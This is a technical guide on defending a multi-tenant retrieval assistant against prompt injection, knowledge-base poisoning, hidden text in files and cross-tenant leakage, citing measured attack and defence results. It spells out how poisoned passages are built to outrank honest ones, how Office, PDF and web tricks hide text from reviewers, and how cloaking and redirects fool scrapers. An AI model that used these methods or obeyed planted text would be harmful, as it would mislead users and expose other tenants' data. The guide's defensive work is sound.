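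An injection classifier is a separate program that flags retrieved text that looks like an instruction to the model. Anthropic calls its version a probe and runs it on tool results before the model acts on them. The probes reduced the stronger Shade attacker's success against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%. But the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios at least once in 200 attempts each, so the probes delayed successful attacks and gave more chances to detect them, but did not rule them out. For Claude Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning, the probes reduced attack success only from 40.30% to 37.51%.

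Classifiers also flag harmless text. One that wrongly flags 0.5% of clean chunks would flag about 300 of the 60,000 in the example. If the assistant dropped flagged chunks, about 2.5% of answers would lose at least one of their five sources. The classifier would probably err most often on manuals, procedures and security training material, because they are full of commands. Having a person review flagged chunks is slower than deleting them, but it keeps legitimate documents, such as the company's own safety manual, in the search.

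### False statements that contain no command

A poisoning attack can succeed even when the model follows its instructions. The system is supposed to find relevant text and answer from it, and the attacker supplies relevant text that is wrong.

Suppose the page owner sells pump seals and wants the assistant to tell people that a competitor's seal fails at 80°C, when it is safe up to 120°C. A planted chunk must meet two conditions. The first is retrieval. For a question q, the planted chunk p must score higher than the fifth-best honest chunk h₅:

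f(q)·f(p) > f(q)·f(h₅)

The second is that p must sway the answer. With p among the five chunks in the prompt, the model must answer "80°C".

A planted passage must rank well in retrieval and lead the model to the attacker's answer, and these conditions can conflict. A chunk that just repeats the question will rank well but won't change the model's answer, while a convincing false paragraph may not contain the right words to rank well. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng et al., 2024) solves this by joining two pieces of text. The first gets the passage retrieved, and can simply be the question itself if the attacker can't inspect the embedding model. The second is a short false passage written by a language model. The attacker tests this second piece by giving it to a model as the only context, and rewrites it until the model returns the chosen answer.

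The researchers added five such texts for each target question to a store of about 2.7 million passages. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. Its search returned five passages, so the planted texts could fill every place, with no legitimate passage to contradict them. PaLM 2 is several generations old, and a current model might detect conflicts between passages more reliably, but there is no conflict to detect if all five agree.

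The size of the store offers little protection. Five poisoned chunks are 0.008% of the example's 60,000, and they were a far smaller share in the *PoisonedRAG* experiment, but they only have to rank above the other chunks that match the same question. Poisoning is therefore easiest on topics the knowledge base barely covers. When an Alder employee asks about Alder's notice period, Alder's own contracts also match the question closely, so they are hard to outrank. A question about an obscure pump seal may have only two or three legitimate chunks that match it at all.

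The attacker needs the question and the false passage to end up in the same 300-token chunk, but the page owner doesn't know where the indexer will cut. Keeping the text short and repeating it down the page mostly solves this problem. Guessing the question is harder, although the guess needn't be exact, because vector search matches paraphrases. An outside supplier who sends Alder a quotation can guess more easily, because it knows roughly what a buyer will ask about its offer.

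A false statement can also make the assistant withhold an answer. An attacker might plant a chunk stating that the manufacturer has withdrawn its temperature data pending a safety review. The assistant would then reasonably tell the employee that no reliable figure is available. Employees are less likely to complain about a missing figure than a wrong one, so the operator may take longer to find the problem.

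### Removing poisoned text without losing good text

Texts planted to target the same question tend to resemble each other, because they all restate the question and support the same answer. A defence can therefore group chunks by the similarity of their vectors and remove unusually tight groups. This works best against an attacker who plants several close copies.

Legitimate documents form tight groups too. Alder's ten contracts probably share a template, so the termination clause appears ten times in nearly the same words, with different notice periods. A filter that deletes tight groups would delete the clauses an employee is asking about. Applying the filter only to scraped pages would spare the contracts but remove specifications that many dealers have copied correctly from the manufacturer. An attacker can also evade the filter by varying the wording or planting a single chunk. The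 operator has to count how many planted chunks the filter catches and how many ordinary questions the assistant can no longer answer.

Another approach is to answer from each chunk separately and take the most common answer. With five chunks, an attacker must then control three to get a majority. Giving each website one vote makes this harder, because several chunks from the same site count only once. But this approach takes five model calls instead of one, and it works badly when an answer depends on combining facts from several chunks. It also works badly when the answer appears in only one chunk, like the clause in Alder's contract, because a majority vote would discard it.

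Voting also assumes that the sources are independent, but the page owner can register three websites and publish the same claim on each. The assistant's note tool can also create false agreement without further work by the attacker, because a saved answer based on a poisoned page looks like a second source.

For many business questions, it makes more sense to ask which source has authority. Alder's signed contract should determine Alder's notice period, even if many web pages give a different one. The orchestrator can apply this preference if the provenance label records who wrote a file as well as who uploaded it. Otherwise, it will rank the outsider's quotation as an Alder document. When no source has clear priority, as with the pump seal, the assistant can report both temperatures and their sources. An engineer who sees that "80°C" comes from a competing seller has a good reason to check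 it.

### Whether better models make the rule unnecessary

The case for relaxing the rule has become stronger. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites as its main evidence a set of 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5. The result depended on auto mode, a setting that combines the probes on incoming text with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded. Anthropic made ten attempts per scenario. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.2%. In a later set of 110 scenarios, one attack on Claude Fable 5 got through auto mode after a classifier had passed the request to the older Opus 4.8.

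A rate of 0.2% may still be too high, because every session of the example assistant uses the same model. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), notes that once someone finds a working attack, it keeps working until the developer changes the model's weights. A page that succeeds against one tenant is therefore likely to succeed against others that ask similar questions. The risk is partly comparable to that of employees, who also fall for fraudulent emails and still keep their email accounts, but employees differ from one another and can warn their colleagues.

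In the post itself, Bruce Schneier holds that prompt injection can't be prevented in general, but that defenses for specific cases are getting much better. Another commenter disputes the first claim, because the paper Schneier links to is about users tricking a model directly, and because future designs might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The builder of the example assistant doesn't need to settle whether a future model could be immune, because today's published injection rates are above zero in many settings, and no published test covers this assistant's particular tools and documents.

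Making a model better at resisting commands also does little to prevent poisoning, because a poisoned passage may not contain any, as with the false temperature for the pump seal. A better model may spot contradictions and implausible claims more often, but it can learn a private fact, such as the discount Alder negotiated last week, only from the documents it retrieves.

Defences can be worth the expense even if every one eventually fails. In OpenAI's internal test of indirect attacks, the success rate fell from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% against GPT-6 Astra. Suppose Alder's staff ask 20 questions that retrieve the outsider's quotation. At those rates, if the readings were independent, the chance of at least one successful injection would fall from about 54% to about 4%. That is a substantial improvement against an outsider who can't see the replies and may only get to send one file,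 but it means less against a page owner whose text comes up thousands of times.

### Evidence without authority

"Untrusted" here means that a chunk has no authority to give instructions. Its text may still be true, and the assistant needs it to answer questions. If a chunk of Alder's contract gives a notice period of 90 days, the assistant should report 90 days and name the contract and page. If a web page contains a request for a copy of that contract by email, the assistant may tell the user about the request, but the request doesn't authorize anyone to send anything.

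TechRepublic advises treating external content as untrusted data and having application code check every tool call against the authenticated user's rights. These checks are the reference monitor's job, and they have to work even when the model fails to treat the content as untrusted.

The rule applies to every chunk, including those from Alder's own files, even though most of Alder's documents are legitimate and its staff wrote many of them. An exception for "Alder's documents" would again treat "internal" as "trusted". It would also gain little, because the assistant can use a contract or price list to answer questions without letting the text start a tool.

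Documents meant to give instructions are the difficult cases. An Alder employee may ask the assistant to follow the company's complaints procedure, which includes looking up a ticket and emailing the customer. The authority to do this comes from the employee, who chose the procedure and asked the assistant to carry it out. That authority is limited to the employee's own rights and doesn't cover other chunks returned by the same search. The model may also follow instructions in those chunks, so the employee should see the email's recipient and text before the tool sends it.

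Retrieved data can misdirect an action even when the instruction is genuine. If the employee asks the assistant to email a supplier and the address comes from a poisoned chunk, the assistant will send a legitimate email to the wrong person. The address has to keep its provenance label when it is passed to the email tool, so that the code guarding the tool can detect that it came from an untrusted source.

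## Taking in uploads and scraped pages

Every later check relies on what the system recorded when a document came in. If the ingestion code labels a Birch file as Alder's, the tenant filter will show it to Alder's staff, and nothing in the search can detect the mistake. For an uploaded file, the procedure has seven steps:

1. The server authenticates the uploader, takes the tenant from the login token and checks that this person may add documents. It ignores any company or author name inside the file, because whoever made the file could type anything there.
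2. An isolated process with no network access converts the file to text.
3. The indexer normalises the text by removing hidden content and converting variant characters to a standard form.
4. It attaches a provenance label.
5. It sets the document's visibility, which is the reader set in that label.
6. It cuts the text into chunks, embeds them and stores each chunk together with its label in a single write.
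7. It logs the identifier of everything it created, so that the operator can remove it later.

Steps 4 and 5 have to come before step 6 because a chunk is searchable as soon as it is in the index. If the label were added later, searches would run on unlabelled chunks in the meantime. Scraped pages go through the same procedure from step 2, with a list of permitted sites in place of the uploader check.

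### Opening the file safely

Apache Tika is a widely used program for extracting text from files. In *CVE-2025-66516*, Allison (2025) announced a critical flaw in Tika that an attacker can trigger with a crafted form inside a PDF. The form is written in XML, which allows a placeholder to name a file or web address whose content should replace it, and a vulnerable parser fetches that content. SecurityWeek lists information leaks and requests sent from the victim's own server among the typical results of such flaws.

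In the example, a Birch user could upload a PDF whose placeholder names a file on the parsing server, such as an Alder contract waiting to be parsed. The parser would copy the contract into the PDF's text, the indexer would label that text as Birch's, and the Birch user could ask the assistant about it. Updating Tika fixes this vulnerability, and isolation limits the damage from future ones. Each file gets its own process, which holds only that file, has no passwords or network connection, and stops after a fixed time.

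### What a person sees and what an extractor reads

A Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is an archive of linked XML parts. Office applies thousands of rules to display them, while most extractors apply only a few. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) put unique marker strings in places where such files can hold text, then ran ten widely used extractors on them. In 31 kinds of place, at least one extractor's output differed from the normal Office view. In 19 of these, the output included text a person would not see, such as speaker notes, image alt text, and text with Word's "hidden" formatting. In the other 12, it omitted visible text, including footers and footnotes.

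Li built five attacks that exploit these differences and tried each one ten times on four chat assistants and four coding agents, as they worked in October 2026.

| Method | What a person sees | What the extractor returns | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden run or alternative text | No security certificate | A false claim to have one | 65% |
| Limit placed in a footer | Maximum pressure of 80 psi | No limit | 58% |
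| Number format | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 88% |
| Order of text boxes | Contractor indemnifies Client | Client indemnifies Contractor | 50% |
| Hidden prefix | authorized | unauthorized | 61% |

None of the files contains an instruction, so an injection classifier has nothing to find. The attacks' success depended mostly on how each product read the file. They misled Claude's chat assistant in 80% of trials but Claude Code in only 24%, because Claude Code often unpacked the archive and inspected its parts. The example assistant can't do that, since it receives only chunks. It is closer to the models in Li's controlled test, where GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 received only text extracted from four of the attacks. All three gave the attacker's answer every time.

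An operator can't simply reject files with these features. In Li's sample of real files, 56% of Word documents had footers, 7% had hidden text, and 71% of presentations had speaker notes. A pump manual can therefore lose its pressure limit even if no one has tampered with it.

Li's remedy, Prism, uses the format's rules to work out what Office would display, which takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document. For layout questions, it uses a slower step that renders the page with two programs and compares the results, which takes about 12 seconds per document. Prism recovered the visible content in all five attacks and in 28 further test files, and raised an alarm on 5 of 193 harmless documents. It doesn't cover some content, such as chart text in spreadsheets, and its fast step failed to catch text half a point high. Twelve seconds is a long delay for a user but acceptable during indexing, which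 processes each document once. The example's 50,000 private chunks correspond to 500 forty-page contracts, so the slow step would take about 100 minutes even if every contract needed it.

PDFs have the same weakness, because a font can draw the letter R while a separate table in the file identifies it to text extractors as A. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 such mismatches. The font trick worked on all six text-extraction pipelines they tested, and each of seven commercial AI services was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of the 25 mismatches. Reading an image of the page avoids many of these tricks, but one web service that resisted them on short PDFs appeared to switch to text extraction on longer ones.

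### What cleaning removes from web text

Web pages offer more places to hide instructions. For *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) built a benchmark called OpenRAG-Soc from 6,200 social-media-style pages, each with a harmless counterpart. They hid instructions in invisible text, off-screen text, image alt text and ARIA labels (descriptions for screen readers), and among zero-width characters, which take up no space on the page. Their test system retrieved chunks from these pages and passed them to a language model. The table shows how often the model followed the hidden instructions.

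| Hiding place | No cleaning | Sanitising | Unicode normalisation | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible text | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alternative text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

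Sanitising strips hidden elements and risky attributes from the page's code. It removed most of the danger from the first three hiding places and almost none from the other two. Unicode normalisation deletes invisible characters and replaces variant characters with standard ones, so it helped mainly against the zero-width attacks. The last column also includes a rule that the model must cite a passage for every sentence, so the 4.7% doesn't measure the effect of cleaning alone.

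Of the attacks that still worked, 49% were commands in plain view, which no cleaning step would remove. Another 31% used invisible or lookalike characters inside blocks of code, and in 20% the user's question resembled the injected task. On 2,350 real web pages, the full set of defences cut the attack success rate from 22.7% to 4.3%, and from 28.9% to 5.4% when the attack text was adapted. The models were Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5, which are old and mostly small. Current models would probably follow fewer of these instructions, so the differences between columns are more useful than the percentages.

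Cleaning adds little delay, but it can damage legitimate text. Sanitising added 3.1% to the response time, and sanitising and normalising together reduced the share of answerable questions by about two percentage points. The standard normalisation, NFKC, turns "10⁵ Pa" into "105 Pa", a serious error in a pump manual. A personal blog post, tianpan.co's *Your RAG Corpus Trust Boundary Is Whoever Can Write to Its Sources*, warns that reducing everything to plain ASCII breaks text in non-Latin scripts. The indexer should therefore keep the original file alongside the cleaned text, so the operator can correct a bad rule and reprocess the file.

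### Fetching pages from the web

The scraper's first defence is a list of permitted sites, but even a reputable site can contain text written by strangers. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes attackers who post on Wikipedia, social media or a forum and wait for a crawler to collect the post. tianpan.co suggests asking whether the operator trusts everyone who can write to the source. A pump manufacturer's manuals might pass that test while the customer forum on the same site would not, so the list should name sections of sites rather than whole sites.

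The page owner can also use the scraper to reach machines they can't reach themselves. Suppose the scraper requests a page about pumps, and the site redirects it to an address inside the operator's network, such as the administration page of the ticket database. The scraper might fetch that page and save it as a public chunk for all 50 tenants. To prevent this, the scraper has to look up the IP address of every hostname, refuse private addresses, connect to exactly the address it checked, and repeat the check after each redirect. A firewall that blocks the scraper from internal machines protects against mistakes in these checks.

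Some sites send crawlers different text than they send people. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, compared how 4,705 popular sites responded to an ordinary browser and to clients that differed only in their declared name. When a client called itself ChatGPT-User, 21.2% of sites refused it and 4.6% sent it altered content. For a bot with an unfamiliar name, which is probably closer to the example's scraper, the figures were 5.7% and 2.9%. Most alterations were ordinary technical variations. Only four sites addressed AI systems in text that the browser never received, including a news publisher that served AI clients a bank's sponsored copy. These figures describe popular sites, so they indicate little about what a hostile page owner would do.

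Chen and colleagues recommend fetching each page a second time as a browser and flagging text that appears only in the crawler's copy. Pages also change between visits, and a simple comparison flagged 7.2% of sites by chance, so the scraper needs two browser copies to measure normal variation. Even then, the scraper may miss some cloaking. According to *A Whole New World* (2025), sites can also recognise crawlers by their network address or by their failure to run JavaScript. A second request from the same machine under a browser's name would not avoid either check.

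A page can also arrive without its content. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, found that 20.9% of the pages a simple scraper received with the web's success code, 200, lacked their main text. The scraper had received bot checks, error pages or empty frames that a script should have filled. If a scraper replaces last month's copy of a manual with a page that reads "Checking your browser", the assistant loses a source and no error appears in the log. Simple tests, such as measuring the length of the text and comparing the text with the site's reply to a nonsense address, caught 86% of unusable responses and wrongly flagged about 5% of good ones.

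Approval applies only to the text that someone examined. The scraper should store a content hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the text does, and check it against the page at every visit. When the hash changes, the old version can stay in use until the new one passes a check. The scraper has to exclude failed fetches before comparing hashes. When Zhang counted every 200 response as real content, the share of cited pages that appeared to have drifted rose from 5.8% to 21.9%. The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance, because changing a seal's limit from 120°C to 80°C alters only a few characters. A workable rule is to hold back pages with changed numbers or new links and accept other edits automatically.

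The permitted list contains domain names, and a domain can change owners. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) describes the problem for Maven Central, a library of software packages that grants publishing rights to whoever controls the matching domain. Someone who registers an expired domain can then publish new versions of packages that other programs already depend on. A scraper's list has the same flaw if a domain stays approved after its owner changes. The operator can compare the domain's registration date with the approval date and suspend the site if the registration is newer. This catches re-registered domains, but a domain sold directly usually keeps its old registration date.

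### The provenance label

The label needs six fields. One of them, the reader set, has a different purpose from the other five, but keeping it in the same record ensures that all six stay together.

| Field | The outsider's quotation | The pump page |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Alder | The operator |
| Supplier | Outside company; uploaded by an Alder employee | The website |
| Source address | Upload number and file name | Full web address after redirects |
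| Time | When the upload arrived | When the scraper fetched the page |
| Content hash | Of the file and of the extracted text | Of the page and of the extracted text |
| Reader set | Alder | All 50 tenants |

The server can fill in every field except the author of an uploaded file, because the uploader may be the only person who knows who wrote it. The upload form should ask whether the file came from outside the company and treat a blank answer as yes.

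Every chunk, summary and embedding made from a document must inherit its label. When an item has several sources, the system has to combine their labels. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, give a rule for this. If R is the reader set and t is a trust level, which the example can derive from the supplier field, then

(R₁, t₁) ∧ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

Only people who can read both sources may read an item derived from them, and the item is only as trusted as the less trusted source. For example, only Alder may read a summary of its contract and the pump page, and the summary has the page's trust level. If an error mixes an Alder chunk with a Birch chunk, nobody may read the result because no one has access to both. The remaining fields don't combine this way, so a derived item should list the identifiers of all its sources.

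Without such a record, a model can make a weak source look reliable by summarising it. *LaunderBench* (2026) gave models a prose briefing without the original pages, and they treated weakly sourced claims as established in 76% to 96% of cases. When a correct provenance record accompanied the briefing, the figure fell to 0 out of 100 for each model, and the models still accepted all 384 well-supported claims. They were following the label, so a wrong label would have misled them just as effectively.

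*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that treating everything derived from untrusted data as untrusted could block much of an assistant's useful work. Tracking which words of a summary came from which source would be less restrictive, but models paraphrase and merge their inputs, and there is no reliable way yet to track sources through that process.

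Embeddings need labels too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an attacker can recover approximate text from a vector, so restricting access to the text alone doesn't protect it. It also recommends recording which embedding model produced each vector, because vectors from different models can't be compared.

### Who may see an upload

Visibility is the most important choice in the procedure. A colleague who misses an answer because a document is too private can ask for access, but if the document is too public, another company may read it before anyone notices, and the operator can't undo that. An upload should therefore stay within the uploader's tenant by default. The upload form can let the uploader restrict visibility further, but not extend it beyond the tenant.

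The outsider's quotation could contain a hidden instruction to search for private documents and send them out. The table shows what that instruction could reach through the search tool.

| Rule for uploads | Who can retrieve the quotation | Private chunks within its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader only | One Alder employee | Alder's 1,000 |
| Uploader's tenant (default) | All Alder staff | Alder's 1,000 |
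| All tenants, without review | Staff of all 50 tenants | 1,000 per session, 50,000 in total |
| All tenants, after review | Alder staff until a reviewer approves it | Alder's 1,000, or all 50,000 if the reviewer misses the instruction |

The first two rules expose the same 1,000 chunks because any Alder employee who asks a question can read all of them. The uploader-only rule still reduces the number of sessions in which the attack can run. None of the rules protects the ticket database, which the assistant reads through its own account.

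Sharing the quotation would also show Birch what price Alder was offered. A document therefore needs two approvals before it moves to the shared space, one from Alder that it may be published and one from the operator that it belongs there. The operator's reviewer should read the extracted text next to the rendered page, because the page would not show hidden text. The approval should apply to one content hash, so that nobody can replace the file afterwards, and the assistant should not be able to grant it.

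A reviewer may spot a command and still miss a false statement. If a Birch employee submits a data sheet with the wrong temperature for a competitor's seal, it will look like any other data sheet. Promoting the sheet should therefore let more people read it without raising its trust level, and its label should still name Birch as the supplier.

Scraped pages reach all 50 tenants without individual review, so adding a site to the permitted list approves all its pages at once. That decision deserves at least as much care as promoting a single upload. Pages that a tenant asks the assistant to fetch should stay private to that tenant, because employees sometimes paste links that open a confidential file for anyone who has the address.

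### Removing a bad source

Removal often starts with a wrong answer that the operator has to trace to its source document. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, log the question, the answer, the document identifiers, the chunk boundaries and the exact text that went into the prompt. They then mask suspicious passages one at a time and run the question again. If the wrong answer disappears, the masked passage probably contributed to it. This can narrow the search to a phrase, so the operator doesn't have to delete a whole chunk that also contains sound information.

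Suppose the operator traces the problem to the pump page. The operator looks up everything that lists the page or its chunks as a source, then everything that lists those items, and continues until nothing new turns up. The result might be three chunks, three vectors, a summary of seal suppliers, a note saved by the assistant and twelve cached answers. The operator blocks all 20 items from search, then deletes them and rebuilds the summary from its remaining sources. The log also shows which users received an answer based on the page, so the operator can warn them.

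Blocking stops the poisoned text from reaching a prompt, but the data may still be on the disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from the vector database ChromaDB using its standard delete command. Searches no longer returned the records, but the researchers recovered all 500 vectors from the index file. In a test on Wikipedia biographies, they turned deleted vectors back into text and recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. The method recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, so the risk depends on the kind of text. An attacker also needs access to the files. None of the example's three attackers has it, but a stolen backup would provide it.

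Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the vectors and destroying the key on deletion, which reduced recovery to zero. This also protects old backups, provided they don't contain the key. Deleting the key from an ordinary SQLite database isn't enough, because the key was still recoverable from the disk.

Even a correct deletion can leave a trace in the search results. Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Ghost Echoes* that the set of retrieved passages shifted measurably after a record was deleted, and with five queries they could detect the deletion with 61.1% accuracy. Some shift is unavoidable because another chunk takes the deleted one's place in the results.

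A deleted source can also return if the scraper fetches the page again, an employee uploads the same quotation again, or the operator restores a backup made before the deletion. The operator should keep a list of the addresses and content hashes of removed sources, stored apart from the backups, and check it at every upload, fetch and restore. The hash matches only exact copies, so the page owner can get past the check by changing a word and moving the page to a new address.

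## Putting tenant authorization into the retrieval query

The labels from ingestion protect nothing until the search uses them. Each result has to be both relevant to the question q and open to the user u. If A(u) is the set of chunks that u may read, the rule is:

result(q, u) = the k chunks in A(u) that score highest for q

Similarity search alone ranks chunks by score but doesn't restrict them to A(u). Adding "I work for Alder" to a question would only move its vector slightly towards texts that mention Alder, including Birch's notes about Alder as a competitor. The builder has to add the restriction to the search, and how they add it affects how many useful chunks the search misses, how long it takes and how much storage it needs.

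### How a vector index searches

Large stores generally use an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which compares a question with only a small fraction of the chunks and usually finds the best matches. Its recall is the share of the true best matches that it returns.

A common design, HNSW, links each chunk's vector to the vectors of similar chunks, forming a graph. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) describes how a search moves through this graph. The search starts in a sparse upper layer, repeatedly moves to a neighbour closer to the question, and descends to a dense bottom layer. There it keeps a queue of the best candidates so far and returns the top k. The queue is typically 5 to 10 times as long as k, so the example assistant would keep 25 to 50 candidates to fill five places.

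Han and colleagues estimate the work in a search as a·log n + b·e + c, where n is the number of chunks in the index, e is the length of the queue, and a, b and c are constants that depend on the machine and the data. Doubling the number of chunks therefore adds little work, but doubling the length of the queue can add a lot.

### Filtering after the search

Post-filtering searches all the data and then removes the chunks that the user is not allowed to read. It is easy to add to an existing system. If the permission check works, post-filtering never returns a forbidden chunk, but it can return too few permitted ones.

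Suppose an Alder employee asks about notice periods. Every tenant's contracts have termination clauses, and these rank far above the scraped pages about pumps, so the search is in effect choosing among the 50 tenants' private chunks. If it fetches 25 candidates to fill five places and the candidates are evenly mixed across tenants, an average of 25 × 1,000/50,000 = 0.5 belong to Alder. In about 60% of such searches (0.98²⁵), none do, and the assistant finds no notice period even though all ten of Alder's contracts state one.

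A search must retrieve 250 candidates to find five Alder chunks on average. About 44% of searches that size would find fewer than five, because the number varies from question to question. A 95% chance of finding at least five requires roughly 450 candidates.

An approximate index needs a further margin. Han and colleagues define an inflation factor as the number of chunks in the index divided by the number the user may read, rounded up. For an index of all 50,000 private chunks, Alder's factor is 50, so a queue of 25 becomes 1,250. That is more than some databases allow. *Honeybee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,000 as a typical upper limit in databases like pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL. If each chunk has 16 links, a queue of 1,250 could also require up to 20,000 comparisons, whereas comparing the question directly with all of Alder's private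 chunks takes 1,000.

The factor for the whole knowledge base is only 6, because an Alder employee may read 11,000 of the 60,000 chunks. This average is misleading for the notice-period question, since nearly all the chunks the employee may read are web pages about other topics.

The number of candidates that post-filtering needs depends more on the user's share of the matching chunks than on the size of the store. If every tenant doubles its documents, Alder still owns 1 in 50 private chunks. If the operator signs up 50 more tenants of the same size, Alder's share halves, and the search needs twice as many candidates. A system can therefore work well for its first few customers and get worse as more sign up, even if the code doesn't change.

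Post-filtering is sensible when users are allowed to read most of the store, and Han and colleagues found that it can then be more efficient than dividing the data. But it loads forbidden chunks into the server's memory before removing them, so careless logging could record them, and the time filtering takes may also reveal something about them.

### Filtering before or during the search

Pre-filtering applies the tenant filter before forbidden chunks can take up places in the search results. The simplest method is to look up the chunks that the user may read and compare the question with each one, which gives perfect recall. With vectors of 384 numbers, comparing a question with 11,000 chunks takes about 4.2 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in a few milliseconds. Han and colleagues found direct comparison faster than HNSW for small groups of vectors, so an operator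 whose tenants are as small as Alder may not need an approximate index.

For larger tenants, the database can apply the filter while it searches the graph. However, if it follows links only to permitted chunks, it can run out of links before it finds the best matches. In an evenly mixed graph of the 50 tenants' private chunks, a chunk with 16 links would average only 0.3 links to chunks of the same tenant. To avoid this, ACORN gives each chunk a longer list of neighbours so that the permitted ones stay connected, and Filtered-DiskANN adds links that take the labels into account. Both use extra memory or building time to keep recall high.

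The word "filter" in a database's documentation doesn't show which method it uses. PostgreSQL's row-level security attaches a permission condition to every query, even if the application code omits it. Zhong and colleagues use this feature with pgvector as their example of post-filtering, because the condition removes rows after the vector search. But Arceo and Narsing list pgvector among the databases that apply filters during the search and keep full recall.

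The operator can test whether the filtered index misses relevant chunks by running a few hundred typical questions through it. It can then compare each question directly with every chunk the user may read, and check how many of the five closest chunks the index returned. The test should include the smallest tenants, because the index is most likely to miss their documents.

### Separate indexes for tenants and groups

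Partitioning divides the store into several indexes, and the server uses the login token to choose which ones to search.

| Design | Chunks stored | Chunks in the indexes that an Alder search uses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One index, post-filtering | 60,000 | 60,000 | Can return too few chunks |
| One index, pre-filtering | 60,000 | 60,000, of which 11,000 can be results | Needs an index that filters well |
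| One index per tenant, each with a copy of the scraped pages | 550,000 | 11,000 | Nine times the storage |
| One private index per tenant and one shared index | 60,000 | 1,000 and 10,000 | Two searches per question and 51 indexes to maintain |

The last design stores each chunk only once, and Alder's searches only touch chunks that Alder may read. It works well because the permissions are simple. Each private chunk belongs to one tenant, and all tenants may read every scraped chunk.

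Permissions inside a company overlap more. If five departments may read the same policy document, giving each department its own index means storing five copies. Zhong and colleagues found that separate indexes for each role, such as "manager" or "HR", took up to seven times the memory of a single shared index. Separate indexes for each user or combination of roles could take more than 50 times the memory of the role indexes, and cut search time by less than half.

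The Honeybee system copies documents only where this speeds up searches enough to justify the memory. The operator sets a memory limit and a minimum recall, and an algorithm assigns documents to overlapping indexes. A table records which indexes cover each user's documents. At best, Honeybee was 13.5 times as fast as row-level security and used 1.24 times the memory. It was about as fast as a separate index for each role, with 90.4% less additional memory. Its indexes can still include documents that a user isn't allowed to read, so it also filters the results.

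Han and colleagues divide the data more finely, into blocks of documents that exactly the same roles may read. Their algorithm copies a block into another index if the storage limit allows, which keeps forbidden documents out of that index. Once storage runs out, it merges blocks instead, which saves space but can mix permitted and forbidden documents. A search starts with the indexes that contain only permitted documents, then looks further into a mixed index only if that index might improve the results. In their own tests, where each query came from a user with one role, the most thorough version was about 9 to 43 times as fast as Honeybee. The comparison matters mainly to operators with many overlapping roles, and the example assistant needs neither method.

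Each chunk should keep a record of who may read it, even in a tenant's private index. If the server sends a question to the wrong tenant's index, a filter on the results can then catch the error.

### What happened with and without a filter

Arceo and Narsing tested the filter with three invented tenants, a finance, an engineering and a legal department. Each had 100 documents of about 512 tokens, with some overlap in subject. The design rests on four assumptions:

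- The login service links each token to the right tenant.
- The system records a document's owner at ingestion, and nobody can change it afterwards.
- The model may leak anything in its prompt.
- The database applies filters correctly.

They tested each of four configurations with 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents, and 90 injection probes. The injection probes tried to override the system's instructions, impersonate a privileged role, exploit a supposed debugging mode or manipulate the context. A probe counted as a leak if the search returned at least one chunk from another tenant.

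| Where the agent's loop ran | Tenant filter | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | No | 98–100% | 72 of 90 |
| Client | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 |
| Server | No | 98–100% | 56 of 90 |
| Server | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 |

The 98–100% cross-tenant leakage rate was measured on questions aimed at another tenant's documents, so ordinary questions would leak less often. In a separate benchmark, where artificial vectors made the tenants' documents very similar, unfiltered search leaked in 52% of queries. In that benchmark, filtering also raised the share of relevant chunks among the top five from 20.0% to 43.3%, because other tenants' chunks no longer took up places.

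The filter added about 19 milliseconds to each search. Contacting the login server took about 14 milliseconds, finding the tenant's store about 5, and evaluating the policy less than 1. The model took 3 to 7 seconds to answer through a commercial service, so a user would not notice the delay.

Post-filtering kept leakage at 0%, but its recall collapsed as the store grew. The search fetched five times as many candidates as it needed.

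| Chunks in the store | Recall of the top five |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

These figures equal 100 divided by the number of chunks, which is the recall from picking 100 candidates at random. A real search picks candidates by similarity, so its recall should fall less steeply. In the notice-period example, the 25 evenly mixed candidates would give a recall of about 0.1 for Alder's five best chunks. That is 50 times better than 0.002 but still too low to help the employee.

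The 0% leakage follows almost directly from the assumptions. If the user's tenant and the labels are correct and the database applies the filter, the query can't return another tenant's chunks. The experiment shows that the filter prevented leakage, and the 300 probes revealed no gap in its implementation, although they don't rule out a low leakage rate. The experiment doesn't show that a real company's login service and labels are correct, because it used a simple stand-in for the login service and documents with known owners.

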